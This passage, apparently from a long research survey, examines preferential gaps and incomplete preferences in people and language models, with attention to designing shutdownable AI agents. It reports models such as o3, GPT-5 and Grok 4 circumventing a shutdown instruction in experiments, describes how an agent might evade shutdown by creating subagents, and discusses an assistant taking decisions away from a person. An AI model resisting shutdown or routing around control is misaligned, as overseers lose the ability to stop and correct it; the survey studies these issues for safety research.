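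A more basic worry about Thornley's definition is that random choice could also come from a complete ranking and a tendency to make mistakes. Cullen and colleagues reply that if a person chooses A over B 70% of the time, it is natural to think they lack a preference, since otherwise they would be deliberately choosing the worse option 30% of the time. This reply is less convincing for a language model, whose answers are somewhat random anyway. Cullen and colleagues decided against a definition based on Bewley's inertia, partly because some choices have no status quo.

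Control questions suggest that the training didn't simply make the models more random about everything. The models still took an action at least 95% of the time when it improved the work at one length without harming it at the other, and at most 8% of the time when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. A model that had become equally random about everything would have done worse. The models' willingness to pay is weaker evidence. General randomness would have moved it towards 50%, and Qwen3-14B fell past that to 44.6% when the gain was small, but Granite 4.2 8B fell only just below 50% and the other two stayed well above it. The researchers also tried to make the original Qwen3-14B more random by raising its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. This barely changed how often it paid, but the comparison is inconclusive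 because the model's choices of length never became as random as they did after training.

### What neutrality would cost

Thorstad doubts that we need agents with preferential gaps. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. Thornley's theorem is about what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. Thorstad argues that an urgent request from a human is evidence that something terrible may happen if the agent carries on, so many agents would then want to stop. An agent that cares what people want would also not be indifferent to interfering with the shutdown button after such a request, so it would violate the theorem's sixth assumption.

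This shows that the theorem applies to fewer agents than it might seem to, but it doesn't help with an agent that doesn't care what people want, which is the case Thornley designed his backup for. Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't always do what we want is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that somebody needs to argue for the second possibility.

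He also finds the experimental evidence thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown at least 88% of the time. Asking them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to comply. None of the tasks involved serious harm, so these results are weak evidence about agents that are pursuing dangerous goals of their own.

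Thorstad's other objection is that POST makes agents less useful. In one of the gridworlds, the agent has two moves, and pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent with the variety reward presses it only some of the time, and would do the same if the extra moves let it collect a thousand coins. Its usefulness score remains perfect, because the agent is scored only against others that ran for the same length of time. Thorstad likens this to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be richer if they hadn't paid.

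He is right that neutrality reduces performance. In the example about the legal case, a neutral agent gives up 0.4 points of expected score. That sacrifice prevents it from resisting shutdown, so some loss is unavoidable if we want an agent that doesn't resist. The people who run an agent can recover part of the loss by running it for longer. But they can't easily do so when the agent would have to protect itself, for example by paying to keep a server running during a long task. Thornley argues that neutral agents would still be useful, because they would work as hard as possible for however long they ran. Nobody has yet measured how much they would lose on realistic work. The updated *Towards shutdownable agents* leaves that for later.

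POST also leaves open one way around shutdown. If creating other agents would help at every possible trajectory length, an agent that satisfies POST will create them, and they might continue after it shuts down. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* accepts this, but points out that exact copies would be neutral too. The original agent also wouldn't give anything up to avoid an early shutdown by hiding what it was doing, so people would be more likely to notice.

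### Giving the shutdown instruction priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) proposes giving up continuity instead. It first assumes that an agent's utility is the sum of a value for the task and a value for how it responds to the shutdown instruction, and rederives Thornley's result. If obeying an instruction to shut down is worth 100, an agent that could gain 101 by finishing its task would disobey. Raising the 100 to a million only raises how valuable the task must be for the agent to disobey.

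In the paper's solution, the agent must prefer to shut down when told to and to stay on when told to stay on. This preference must have lexical priority over the task, so the agent compares options first by whether they follow the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can then make up for disobedience. Such an agent can have complete preferences, but no real-valued utility function represents them.

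This avoids Thorstad's objection that the agent has no interest in running for longer, since it can value extra time whenever nobody has told it to stop. But if obedience has lexical priority over everything else, the agent should sacrifice any amount of work to make its obedience even slightly more certain, and it might never get round to the task. The proposal also requires the agent to learn the right response to each instruction, which the paper says is hard to do from data about people's preferences. Thornley chose POST partly to avoid relying on an agent to learn what people want.

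The same paper also uses incomplete preferences to describe the human who gives the instructions. It proves that an AI assistant will always leave the final decision to a human it knows to be fully rational, but may not if the human seems to make mistakes. A person forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different days, and an assistant that assumes completeness will mistake this for irrationality. It would then have less reason to let that person switch it off, even though their choices reflected only a preferential gap.

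## Testing people and language models for preferential gaps

Suppose someone has to choose between the legal and the musical career and picks law. They may prefer law, or they may be indifferent or have a preferential gap and have picked law because they had to pick something. They may even prefer music and have made a mistake. As Danan (2005) points out in *Dissertation Abstract*, choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if we assume that preferences are complete, but completeness is the assumption we want to test.

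An indifferent agent, an agent with a gap and an agent that makes many mistakes could all pick law half the time, so repeating the question doesn't tell them apart. Adding a small bonus to one option helps. As before, A is the legal career, B is the musical career and A+ is the legal career with a raise. The table shows how often different agents would pick the first option in each pair if they pick at random when they have no preference.

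| Agent | A or B | A+ or A | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between A and B | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a gap between B and each legal career | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Values A and B equally but judges every option unreliably | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Doesn't care about the raise | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A preferential gap shows up when the raise settles the choice between the two legal careers but not the choice between law and music. A test therefore needs three comparisons: law with music, law with the raise with law without it, and law with the raise with music. Without the second, we can't tell a gap from a lack of interest in the raise.

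Economists have used two other methods. One is to let people pay a small fee to postpone the choice. An indifferent person gains nothing by waiting, whereas someone with a gap may want to put the decision off. But people with complete preferences may also pay if they expect their tastes to change. The other method is to improve one option in steps and, at each step, offer to choose at random on the person's behalf. An indifferent person should accept this offer at one step at most. Someone with a gap may accept it at several, but so may someone who likes to randomise for its own sake.

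### Hard cases on a questionnaire

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) put the three comparisons to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They asked 99 people to imagine choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist, and 97 others between careers at two law firms. The bonus was two extra holidays. Participants could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse.

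Of the people who at first preferred neither law firm, 84.7% preferred the one that offered extra holidays. Of the 42 people who at first had no preference between law and art, 33 (78.6%) still had none when the legal career came with extra holidays. A second study asked people to choose between an evening with friends and doing sports, and between two fitness clubs, and then added a one-dollar bonus to one option in each pair. Among those undecided about each pair before the bonus, 60% still had no preference between the evening with friends and sports, while 77.4% chose the fitness club with the bonus.

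People clearly respond differently to the two kinds of choice, but the third comparison weakens the evidence for gaps. Of the 33 people whom the holidays didn't sway, only 20 said the legal career was better with the extra holidays than without them. The other 13 may simply not have cared about two holidays. So 20 of the 99 people gave the full pattern of answers we would expect from a gap, compared with one of the 97 who chose between law firms.

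Messerli and Reuter describe these 20 people as violating transitivity. They have in mind the condition that if A+ is better than A, and B is not better than A, then A+ is better than B. This follows from the transitivity axiom only if preferences are complete. Someone with a gap between B and each legal career breaks the condition without violating the axiom. But the questionnaire had no separate answer for "equally good", so the 20 people may instead have been indifferent and intransitive, as in Raleigh's reversal of the small-improvement argument.

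Raleigh disputes Messerli and Reuter's claim that their version of the small-improvement argument doesn't involve transitivity. Their version swaps equally good options for each other, so it relies on a form of transitivity. The participants' answers therefore imply a gap only if we assume their preferences are transitive.

In *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two university courses that they couldn't rank, and then offered a 5% discount on one of them. They also asked 161 people to name two foreign countries where they might live for either one year or 25 years, with an extra dollar a week in one of them.

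| Choice | People the bonus didn't move | Of these, preferred the bonus when the options were otherwise identical |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 | 6 |
| Events | 14 | 3 |
| Courses | 29 | 17 |
| Countries, for one year | 39 | 13 |
| Countries, for 25 years | 42 | 22 |

Reuter and Messerli conclude that most people give the full pattern only when a choice is important, though the difference between one year and 25 years falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.084). Most people do seem to care about the bonus even in the less important choices. When the researchers asked 103 other people only whether a discounted option was better than the same option at full price, between 85% and 91% said yes. Some people in the main study had named two options they couldn't rank, then answered "neither better nor worse" when one of them came with a bonus. They seem to have repeated that answer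 when asked to compare the same option with and without the bonus. A questionnaire that asks the same person all of these questions in a row may therefore miss real gaps.

### Are the options incomparable?

Messerli and Reuter also tested whether people treat the options in a hard case as incomparable. Of 155 people, 71 had no preference between a career as a lawyer and one as an architect. The researchers asked these 71 how important holidays were to them, and how many extra holidays, from 0 to 21, would make them choose one of the careers. On average, they said about nine extra holidays.

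Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers are incomparable, anyone won over by the holidays must be choosing for the holidays alone. People who care more about holidays should then need fewer of them. But the correlation between how much people cared about holidays and how many they needed was only −0.07 and wasn't significant. The researchers take this as evidence that people can compare the careers, at least roughly, although they accept that other hard cases may differ.

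This evidence is weak. With 71 people, the result is compatible with a true correlation of about −0.3. More importantly, the other theories also seem to predict a negative correlation. If holidays matter twice as much to one person as to another, half as many should be enough to settle the choice, whether the careers are incomparable, on a par or roughly equal. So the missing correlation is as puzzling for parity as for incomparability, and may only mean that people are bad at rating how much they care about holidays. The answers suggest that these gaps are limited in size, but the scale had no option for people who thought no number of holidays would be enough.

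Another proposed mark of a hard case is that tossing a coin would be inappropriate. Reuter and Messerli found no sign of this. Among people whom the discount didn't sway, 15 of 29 would toss a coin between two courses, compared with 14 of the 25 whom it did. The two groups also gave similar answers for drinks and events. Willingness to toss a coin depended instead on the importance of the choice: 74.7% would do so to decide where to live for a year, but only 50% would for 25 years. These results are compatible with Chang's claim that a coin can't settle which option is *better*, since someone can agree with her and still use a coin to choose. But they do mean we can't detect gaps by asking people whether they would toss a coin.

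### Experiments with money at stake

The participants in these studies only imagined their choices. By contrast, in Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment (*Are preferences complete?*, 2006), people chose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and could pay a small amount to postpone the decision to a later session. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Cettolin and Riedl (*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, 2015) object that this conclusion requires a further assumption about how incomplete preferences relate to a liking for flexibility.

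Cettolin and Riedl instead let subjects leave a choice to chance. Subjects picked a winning colour, red or black, and then made 21 choices between two urns of a hundred balls. Drawing a ball of the winning colour paid €15. One urn contained only red balls in the first choice, 95 red and 5 black in the second, and so on until it contained only black balls. The other always held the same unknown mixture. Subjects could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them. One of the 21 choices, drawn at random, counted for payment.

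A subject who thinks the chance of winning with the unknown urn is exactly 50% is indifferent only when the first urn also offers 50%, so they should let the device choose at most once. A subject like Bewley's agent, who thinks the chance is anywhere between 40% and 60%, has a gap when the first urn offers 45%, 50% or 55%, and may use the device all three times. About half of the subjects used it more than once.

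Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In another experiment, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a certain payment, and subjects rarely used the device more than once. The pattern returned when they restored the unknown urn with a higher prize. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), also rejects intransitive indifference as an explanation.

People with complete preferences might instead use the device to hedge against the unknown urn, which is harder to exclude. In the published version, Cettolin and Riedl say only that the first result conflicts with complete preferences that also satisfy certainty independence, meaning that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never changes their ranking. They designed a second experiment to separate incomplete preferences from complete ones that lack this property. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy,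 Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) developed a mechanism for the same purpose. It identifies the choices that broad classes of complete preferences allow, so any choice outside that set is evidence of a gap. They found that when people's choices didn't fit ordinary expected utility, flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't explain them either. They conclude that people randomise because of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

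These experiments give better evidence of gaps than the questionnaires do, but the gaps are of a different kind. Everyone in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment preferred €15 to nothing, and was unsure only of the chance of getting it. The experiments support Bewley's model of uncertain probabilities, but they don't show that people have gaps between options they fully understand, such as two careers.

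### Language models that must answer A or B

Most researchers who study the preferences of language models use forced choices. *Utility Engineering*, for example, asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to respond with only "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the paper pooled the answers. Larger models favoured one outcome more consistently, which the paper treats as a sign of emerging completeness. The chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes also fell with size, to below 1% in the largest models.

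Decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness. An indifferent agent has complete preferences but may split its answers evenly. A model with a preferential gap may still choose the same option every time, for example the outcome its training data mentions more often, and so appear completely decisive. Pooling answers from both orders of the options also makes a model that always picks the first one listed seem undecided. The largest models' answers contain few cycles and so fit a ranking well, but a model that fills its gaps consistently would also produce few cycles.

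Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured completeness differently. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. Their completeness index is the probability that the model's next token (the next unit of text it produces) is one of the permitted labels. For proprietary models, it is usually the share of sampled answers that contain a permitted label. The reflexivity index in the table comes from a choice between two identical portfolios. It is 1 if the model is equally likely to give either label, and 0 if it always gives the same one.

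| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
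| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 |

Ten of the twelve models score above 0.96 for completeness, but the index measures whether a model follows the instruction to answer with a label. A model with a gap between every pair of portfolios would get a perfect score if it always answered "A". The reflexivity scores show that this is a real possibility. When the two portfolios are identical, Gemma 4 31B gives the same label almost every time, so the label or its position must be determining the answer.

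Other results are better evidence that the models have orderly preferences over portfolios. After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that one formula, expected return minus a penalty for risk, explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' relative scores for the two labels. But two numbers describe each portfolio completely, and we wouldn't expect to find hard cases in choices like this.

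Models look much less decisive when they don't have to choose one option. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and also allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time. Leaving out the neutral comparisons made the models' stated rankings better match their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many of the forced answers about values didn't reflect a stable preference.

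A neutral answer still doesn't establish a preferential gap. Someone who could rank every particular case could sensibly answer "depends" when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. Mahajan and colleagues also didn't improve one of the options to see whether "Equal Preference" meant indifference.

Models are also unreliable at recognising gaps in preferences that someone describes to them. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OSS-120B incomplete information about people's preferences, then asked questions that this information sometimes couldn't settle. When a person's ranking of single items didn't determine which of two bundles they preferred, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the better top item, even if it had only one item and the other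 had twenty. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

On questions about single items, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often made the opposite mistake, labeling two items incomparable when the stated preferences ranked them. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose it even when the question had a definite answer. These tests concern other people's preferences, but they are a reason not to rely on a model's reports about its own preferential gaps.

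### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single ranking could explain a model's choices. They used DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared every pair among 50 jokes, 50 cities (by population), 50 isotopes (by half-life) and 50 people whom a runaway car might hit. They repeated each comparison with four wordings, both orders and random labels.

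If a model has one ranking and makes independent random errors of the same typical size about every option, its choices should obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. Chawla and colleagues compared the violations they observed with those expected by chance under such a ranking. In nearly every combination of model and task, they found more violations than chance could explain, even when they held the wording and order fixed.

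The result doesn't rule out every model that combines a single ranking with independent errors. The model in *Utility Engineering* allows larger errors about some outcomes than others, which can break the rule. But that model can't explain a cycle in the majority of answers, such as the one GPT-OSS 20B produced when it had to choose whom to sacrifice. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

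Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and that each answer follows one of them, chosen at random. In the runaway car task, they estimate the effective number of rankings at 4.89 in DeepSeek-R1 14B, 3.86 in GPT-OSS 20B and 1.00 in Gemma 4 31B. A mixture of rankings often predicts unseen comparisons better than a single ranking. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B, with effectively one ranking, also violates strong stochastic transitivity in this task.

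A mixture of rankings can look just like a gap. Suppose that 60% of the time a model follows a ranking that favours law, that 40% of the time it follows one that favours music, and that both rank A+ above A. It will pick A over B 60% of the time, A+ over A every time, and A+ over B still 60% of the time. The raise decides the choice between the two legal careers but doesn't change how often the model picks law over music.

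A model that follows one ranking at a time and an agent with gaps differ when there are more options or more choices. If the menu also contains a compromise that is second best on both rankings, the model will never choose it, but the agent may. A model that picks a new ranking for every choice may also swap A+ for B and then B for A. With the weights above, it would do so 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. An agent with gaps can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down.

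Whether a language model with several rankings has incomplete preferences depends on what we count as a preference. If a preference has to be stable from one answer to the next, the language model prefers one option to another only where its rankings agree, as in the multi-utility model. If each answer expresses a preference that lasts only for that answer, the language model's preferences are complete but keep changing.

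A model may also have several rankings because it is confused. DeepSeek-R1 14B usually ranks Denver 41st by population among the 50 cities, but two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third. Denver has a definite population, so the model is making a mistake. Jokes and moral dilemmas have no agreed answer we could use to tell a mistake from a real conflict of values.

The method also removes some of the best evidence of gaps. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or say they are picking at random. But the researchers force a choice and discard any answer without a valid label. They also leave out human ratings that judged neither joke funnier.

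### A small-improvement test for a language model

No published experiment seems to have put a language model through a full small-improvement test, though Cullen and colleagues came close with the models they trained to vary their run length. A proper test would have five steps:

1. Choose two very different options, such as grants to a hospital and to an orchestra, between which the model's choices vary.
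2. Find an improvement that the model cares about. It should almost always prefer the improved hospital grant to the original one, whichever comes first.
3. Compare the hospital grant with the orchestra grant while improving the hospital grant in small steps, then do the same while improving the orchestra grant.
4. Repeat every comparison many times in separate conversations, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and vary the wording, labels and order.
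5. Run the same test on two options that the model should value equally, such as grants to two equally good hospitals.

When the choice is between the two hospitals, even the first improvement should be enough for the model to choose the improved one. If the model has a gap between the hospital and the orchestra, the share of answers favouring the hospital should stay level over several steps and rise only when the improvement is large.

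The small steps are necessary because another kind of error can look like a gap. Suppose the model has a single ranking but judges the value of hospitals differently each time it answers. It will always prefer the improved hospital grant to the original, because the error affects both equally, but a small improvement will make little difference to how often it chooses the hospital over the orchestra. Each step should still raise the hospital's share of choices slightly, whereas with a gap the share can stay level. A researcher needs about 1,600 answers at each step to reliably distinguish a share of 50% from one of 55%, which is impractical with people but easy with a model.

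A researcher can read the exact probability of each label from an open-weight model that answers immediately, as Buchanan and Foster did. One of their tests improves a portfolio in steps, from worse than another portfolio to better than it. But they recorded only whether the model's preference switched from one portfolio to the other, not whether its choices stayed level over some of the steps.

Researchers should also analyse the two orders separately. If they pool them, a model that picks the first option whenever it has no preference will choose each option exactly 50% of the time, which looks like random choice. If a small improvement overrides this habit when the model chooses between two hospital grants, but not when it chooses between the hospital and the orchestra, the model probably has a gap. The size of the improvement needed to override the habit in the second choice then measures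 how large the gap is.

The test will miss a model that has a gap but always settles it in favour of the orchestra, because the model will seem to prefer the orchestra. Researchers could catch some of these cases by telling the model that one grant is already in place. A model with Bewley's inertia would keep whichever grant was in place when offered a slightly improved version of the other, but so would a model that places extra value on whatever is already in place.

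## What a machine should do when options are on a par

If Chang is right that human values contain hard cases, a company that uses software to choose between job applicants will sometimes face two who are on a par. Most programs would give each applicant a score and recommend whoever scored higher, even if the difference was tiny. Chang thinks such a program misrepresents the company's values, because it treats a hard choice as an easy one.

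### Two mistakes about values

Chang (2025) argues in *Aligning AI with Human Values* that more data and human feedback can't correct two mistakes AI developers make about values.

One is to pursue a value through a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Amazon wanted a program to find the best applicants, and trained it to look for people like those the company had already hired. Most of them were men, so the program marked down CVs that mentioned, for example, a women's chess club. Chang thinks every proxy fails in some circumstances. She wants programs to take facts about value as inputs, such as that an applicant is productive, instead of facts about where the applicant went to school. A program could get these facts from experts' judgements, or infer them from what people post online.

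This may only move the problem to an earlier step. Chang replies that the program would use the posts only to find the content of a judgement, and would then calculate with that content. But if the people who make the judgements are biased, the program will still inherit their bias.

The other mistake is to assume that there are only three value relations. Current programs can recommend one option, recommend the other or suggest a coin toss, and Chang wants them to be able to report a hard choice as well. She also objects that engineers often handle trade-offs by giving each criterion a weight and adjusting the weights until the results look right. Weights that suit a few test cases may not suit others. She therefore proposes "small ai", with a separate program for each group of choices that involve the same values, so a factory and a philosophy department would need different hiring programs.

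Chang calls this design the Parity Framework. Each of its programs takes values as inputs, covers one kind of choice, and hands hard choices to people.

### From two applications to a decision

In Chang's example, a widget factory has two leading applicants. Arun is very productive but not much of a team player, while Bing is less productive but creative and good in a team. Two more applicants, Charlie and Delicia, apply later. In one version of the model she considers, each criterion has a range of weights. For example, productivity might get between 40% and 60% of the weight, and creative teamwork the rest. The program ranks one applicant above another only if they score higher at every weighting in the range.

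| Applicant | Productivity | Teamwork | Total if productivity gets 40% | Total if productivity gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Bing | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Charlie | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Delicia | 6 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

Bing is ahead at one end of the range and Arun at the other, so the program reports a hard choice. Raising Arun's productivity score by half a point wouldn't change this. The program sends both files to the hiring committee, along with its assessments.

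The committee can then commit or drift, in Chang's sense. If it commits to productivity on the firm's behalf, the program makes the smallest change to the weights that puts Arun ahead, while keeping its earlier rankings. In this case, it could raise the bottom of the range to just above 50%. If the committee drifts towards Arun, the program records the choice but continues to treat the pair as a hard case.

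The difference affects later applicants. Choosing between Charlie and Delicia would have been hard under the old weights, but after the commitment Charlie is ahead across the whole range. Chang therefore insists that the commitment be real. If the committee only pretended to commit, the program would stop flagging choices that were still hard for the firm. Even a machine that could predict the committee's commitments perfectly would have to ask the committee, because in her view only an actual commitment creates a new reason.

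Chang adds that a false commitment could make the program flag easy choices as hard. That depends on how the weights change. Raising the bottom of the range can't create hard cases, because anyone who was ahead across the old range is also ahead across the narrower one. Moving the whole range up, say to between 51% and 71%, can create hard cases. But if each commitment only narrows the range, the firm's hard cases will gradually disappear, and the program will end up close to an ordinary one with fixed weights, though the committee will have chosen those weights.

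### What a machine cannot settle

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parity limits what AI can do. Machine learning uses an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number and so cannot represent parity. Goodman also criticises attempts to infer a person's values from their behaviour, because someone who picks apple pie over lemon sorbet may think the two are on a par and may have had no preference before choosing.

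Goodman is right that a single score can't represent parity, but it doesn't follow that no program can. The hiring program above detects a hard case using only numbers.

Goodman also claims that people should make these choices. His example is a hiring program that has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some of the most plausible conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman concludes that certain definitions are on a par, that only people can commit to one of them, and that it would be "unconscionable" to leave this to a machine. But two definitions can conflict even if one is better, so the proof doesn't establish parity. A company might also want people to be accountable for its definition of fairness whether or not the choice is hard.

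In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren think robots face an added difficulty because parity isn't transitive. A robot that knows everyone's height can work out who is taller than whom, but they think the training data would have to specify parity separately for each pair. A hundred applicants make 4,950 pairs. They consider this a reason rival theories would be easier for robots to use.

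The difficulty seems smaller than they suggest. The hiring program identifies the hard pairs from each applicant's scores and a range of weights, so nobody has to label them. Non-transitivity also arises on rival theories. For example, if hard cases are due to vagueness, "neither is definitely better" can hold between Arun and Bing, and between Bing and a slightly improved Arun, but not between the two versions of Arun.

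Laitinen and Sahlgren also argue that a robot can't commit itself to an option, because its choices don't create reasons the way a person's promises do. They then consider who could commit on its behalf. Its designers could program it always to choose P over R, but it might then face a hard choice between P and a slightly improved R. The designers may also lack the authority, just as an outsider can't decide for a meeting in advance. The robot's user could decide each case as it came up, but a delivery robot would have to stop and phone them.

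One proposal is that a robot might treat both options as good enough and flip a coin. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, holds that it is "never intrinsically permissible" to settle a hard choice this way, meaning that the comparison between the options never justifies it. She allows that other considerations, such as being in a hurry, can justify it. So even on her view, a delivery robot could sometimes toss a coin between two routes.

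### When there is no time to ask

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that current AI agents can't deal with hard choices and distinguishes two problems. The identification problem is that they can't tell when a choice is hard. The resolution problem is that, even if they could tell, they couldn't settle the choice through deliberation as people do.

The identification problem arises because engineers usually build agents to optimise. An agent that adds up weighted objectives always ranks one option above the other or ties them. Another common method keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another, so it also keeps options that aren't hard to choose between. It would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since each offers something the other lacks, and two baskets of fruit between which someone was exactly indifferent.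 A language model can produce text saying that a choice is hard, but Wang thinks it is playing the part of a decision-maker and not weighing objectives of its own.

Wang describes three consequences for alignment:

- Developers can't give an agent the right weights for efficiency and fairness if no precise weights are right.
- People may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as we would distrust Sartre's pupil if he had chosen easily between his mother and the Free French.
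- Data about choices can mislead, because people may pick an option without preferring it, or form the preference only after deliberating.

Wang doesn't think agents should always hand hard choices to people. A self-driving car chooses a new path at every time step, and returning control to the driver whenever safety conflicted with comfort would be dangerous. Trading and some medical decisions raise the same problem. Chang accepts that her approach will be too slow for some uses, and replies that AI is less suitable for areas full of hard cases. Her reply is more convincing for prison sentences than for driving, where a human driver would have no time to deliberate either.

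Wang proposes to solve the identification problem with an ensemble of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. If every model scores the same option higher, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent, and if the models disagree, the choice is hard. The ensemble puts the multi-utility representation into practice. In the hiring example, a model that gave productivity 40% of the weight would rank Bing higher, and one that gave it 60% would rank Arun higher. But every model would rank preventing the Holocaust above the cake, because no permissible weighting ranks the cake higher.

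The weights are difficult to choose. If the models all gave productivity a weight of between 55% and 65%, they would all favour Arun and the hard case would vanish. Wang wants the ensemble to reflect the permissible weightings, but doesn't give a method for finding them.

The resolution problem would remain. Wang says that an agent resolves a hard choice by reconsidering its priorities until it prefers one option, and that no known technology lets AI agents do this as people do. Some programs can modify their own reward models, but people design the process and its purpose. Wang also doubts that we should want agents to go further. An agent that could revise its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours and would be harder to interpret, and people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. Wang also gives reasons in favor of letting agents resolve hard choices, and doesn't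 reach a verdict. There may be cases where nobody has time to decide and a coin toss seems inappropriate. A coin toss would also weaken the link between an agent's objectives and its actions, which would matter if we ever hold AI agents accountable.

One of Wang's own examples suggests a way to avoid both constant handovers and agents that revise their objectives. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, showed how each traded off deaths against regional inequality and transport distance, and left policymakers to choose among the best. People still make the hard choice, but only once and with time to deliberate. A program can then use the chosen rule to rank the patients for every liver that arrives.

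### Letting people answer "cannot compare"

Developers who want a machine to learn which choices are hard need data from people who were able to say so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes letting people who compare two options answer that they can't rank them. Without that answer, an assistant may mistake a preferential gap for irrationality, which could lead it to take a decision away from someone.

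Suppose a woman values careers in two ways, with scores of (10, 2) for law and (2, 10) for music. When she has to choose, she takes a weighted average of the two scores, but the weight she gives the first varies from day to day. If that weight is normally distributed around 55% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it will be above 50% about 84% of the time, and she will then pick law. An assistant that assumes she has a single ranking would value law at 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 2 = 6.4 and music at 5.6, and would wrongly conclude that she makes a mistake the other 16% of the time. If the assistant is certain of these values, it expects 0.84 × 6.4 + 0.16 × 5.6 = 6.27 from letting her decide and 6.4 from choosing law for her, so it chooses for her.

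If she can decline to rank the careers, the assistant can learn both sets of scores. The paper proves that no alternative is then better than leaving the decision to her, provided that she is rational. This does not guarantee that the assistant will ask her, because it may have a preferential gap between asking her and deciding for her. It needs a further rule requiring it to ask.

To learn from such answers, a program has to estimate several utility functions instead of one. The paper tests this on a simulated person with two functions, who may select more than one option from each set. This person selects only the first option when the scores are (9.47, 3.05) and (7.25, 1.79), but selects both when the scores are (9.47, 3.05) and (9.1, 8.88). From 100 such choices, the program recovered two functions that lead to the same choices. Estimating several functions is harder than estimating one,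 so according to the paper, an assistant will probably be less certain and ask for help more often.

Wang doubts that this would work with real people, because few can reliably tell incomparable options from equal ones or from options they are unsure about. Experts might do better, but a small group of them wouldn't represent everyone. However, people may not need to make this distinction themselves. If they say only that they can't choose, researchers can then use a small-improvement test, though the questionnaires on hard cases suggest that this will be difficult.

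### What researchers have built

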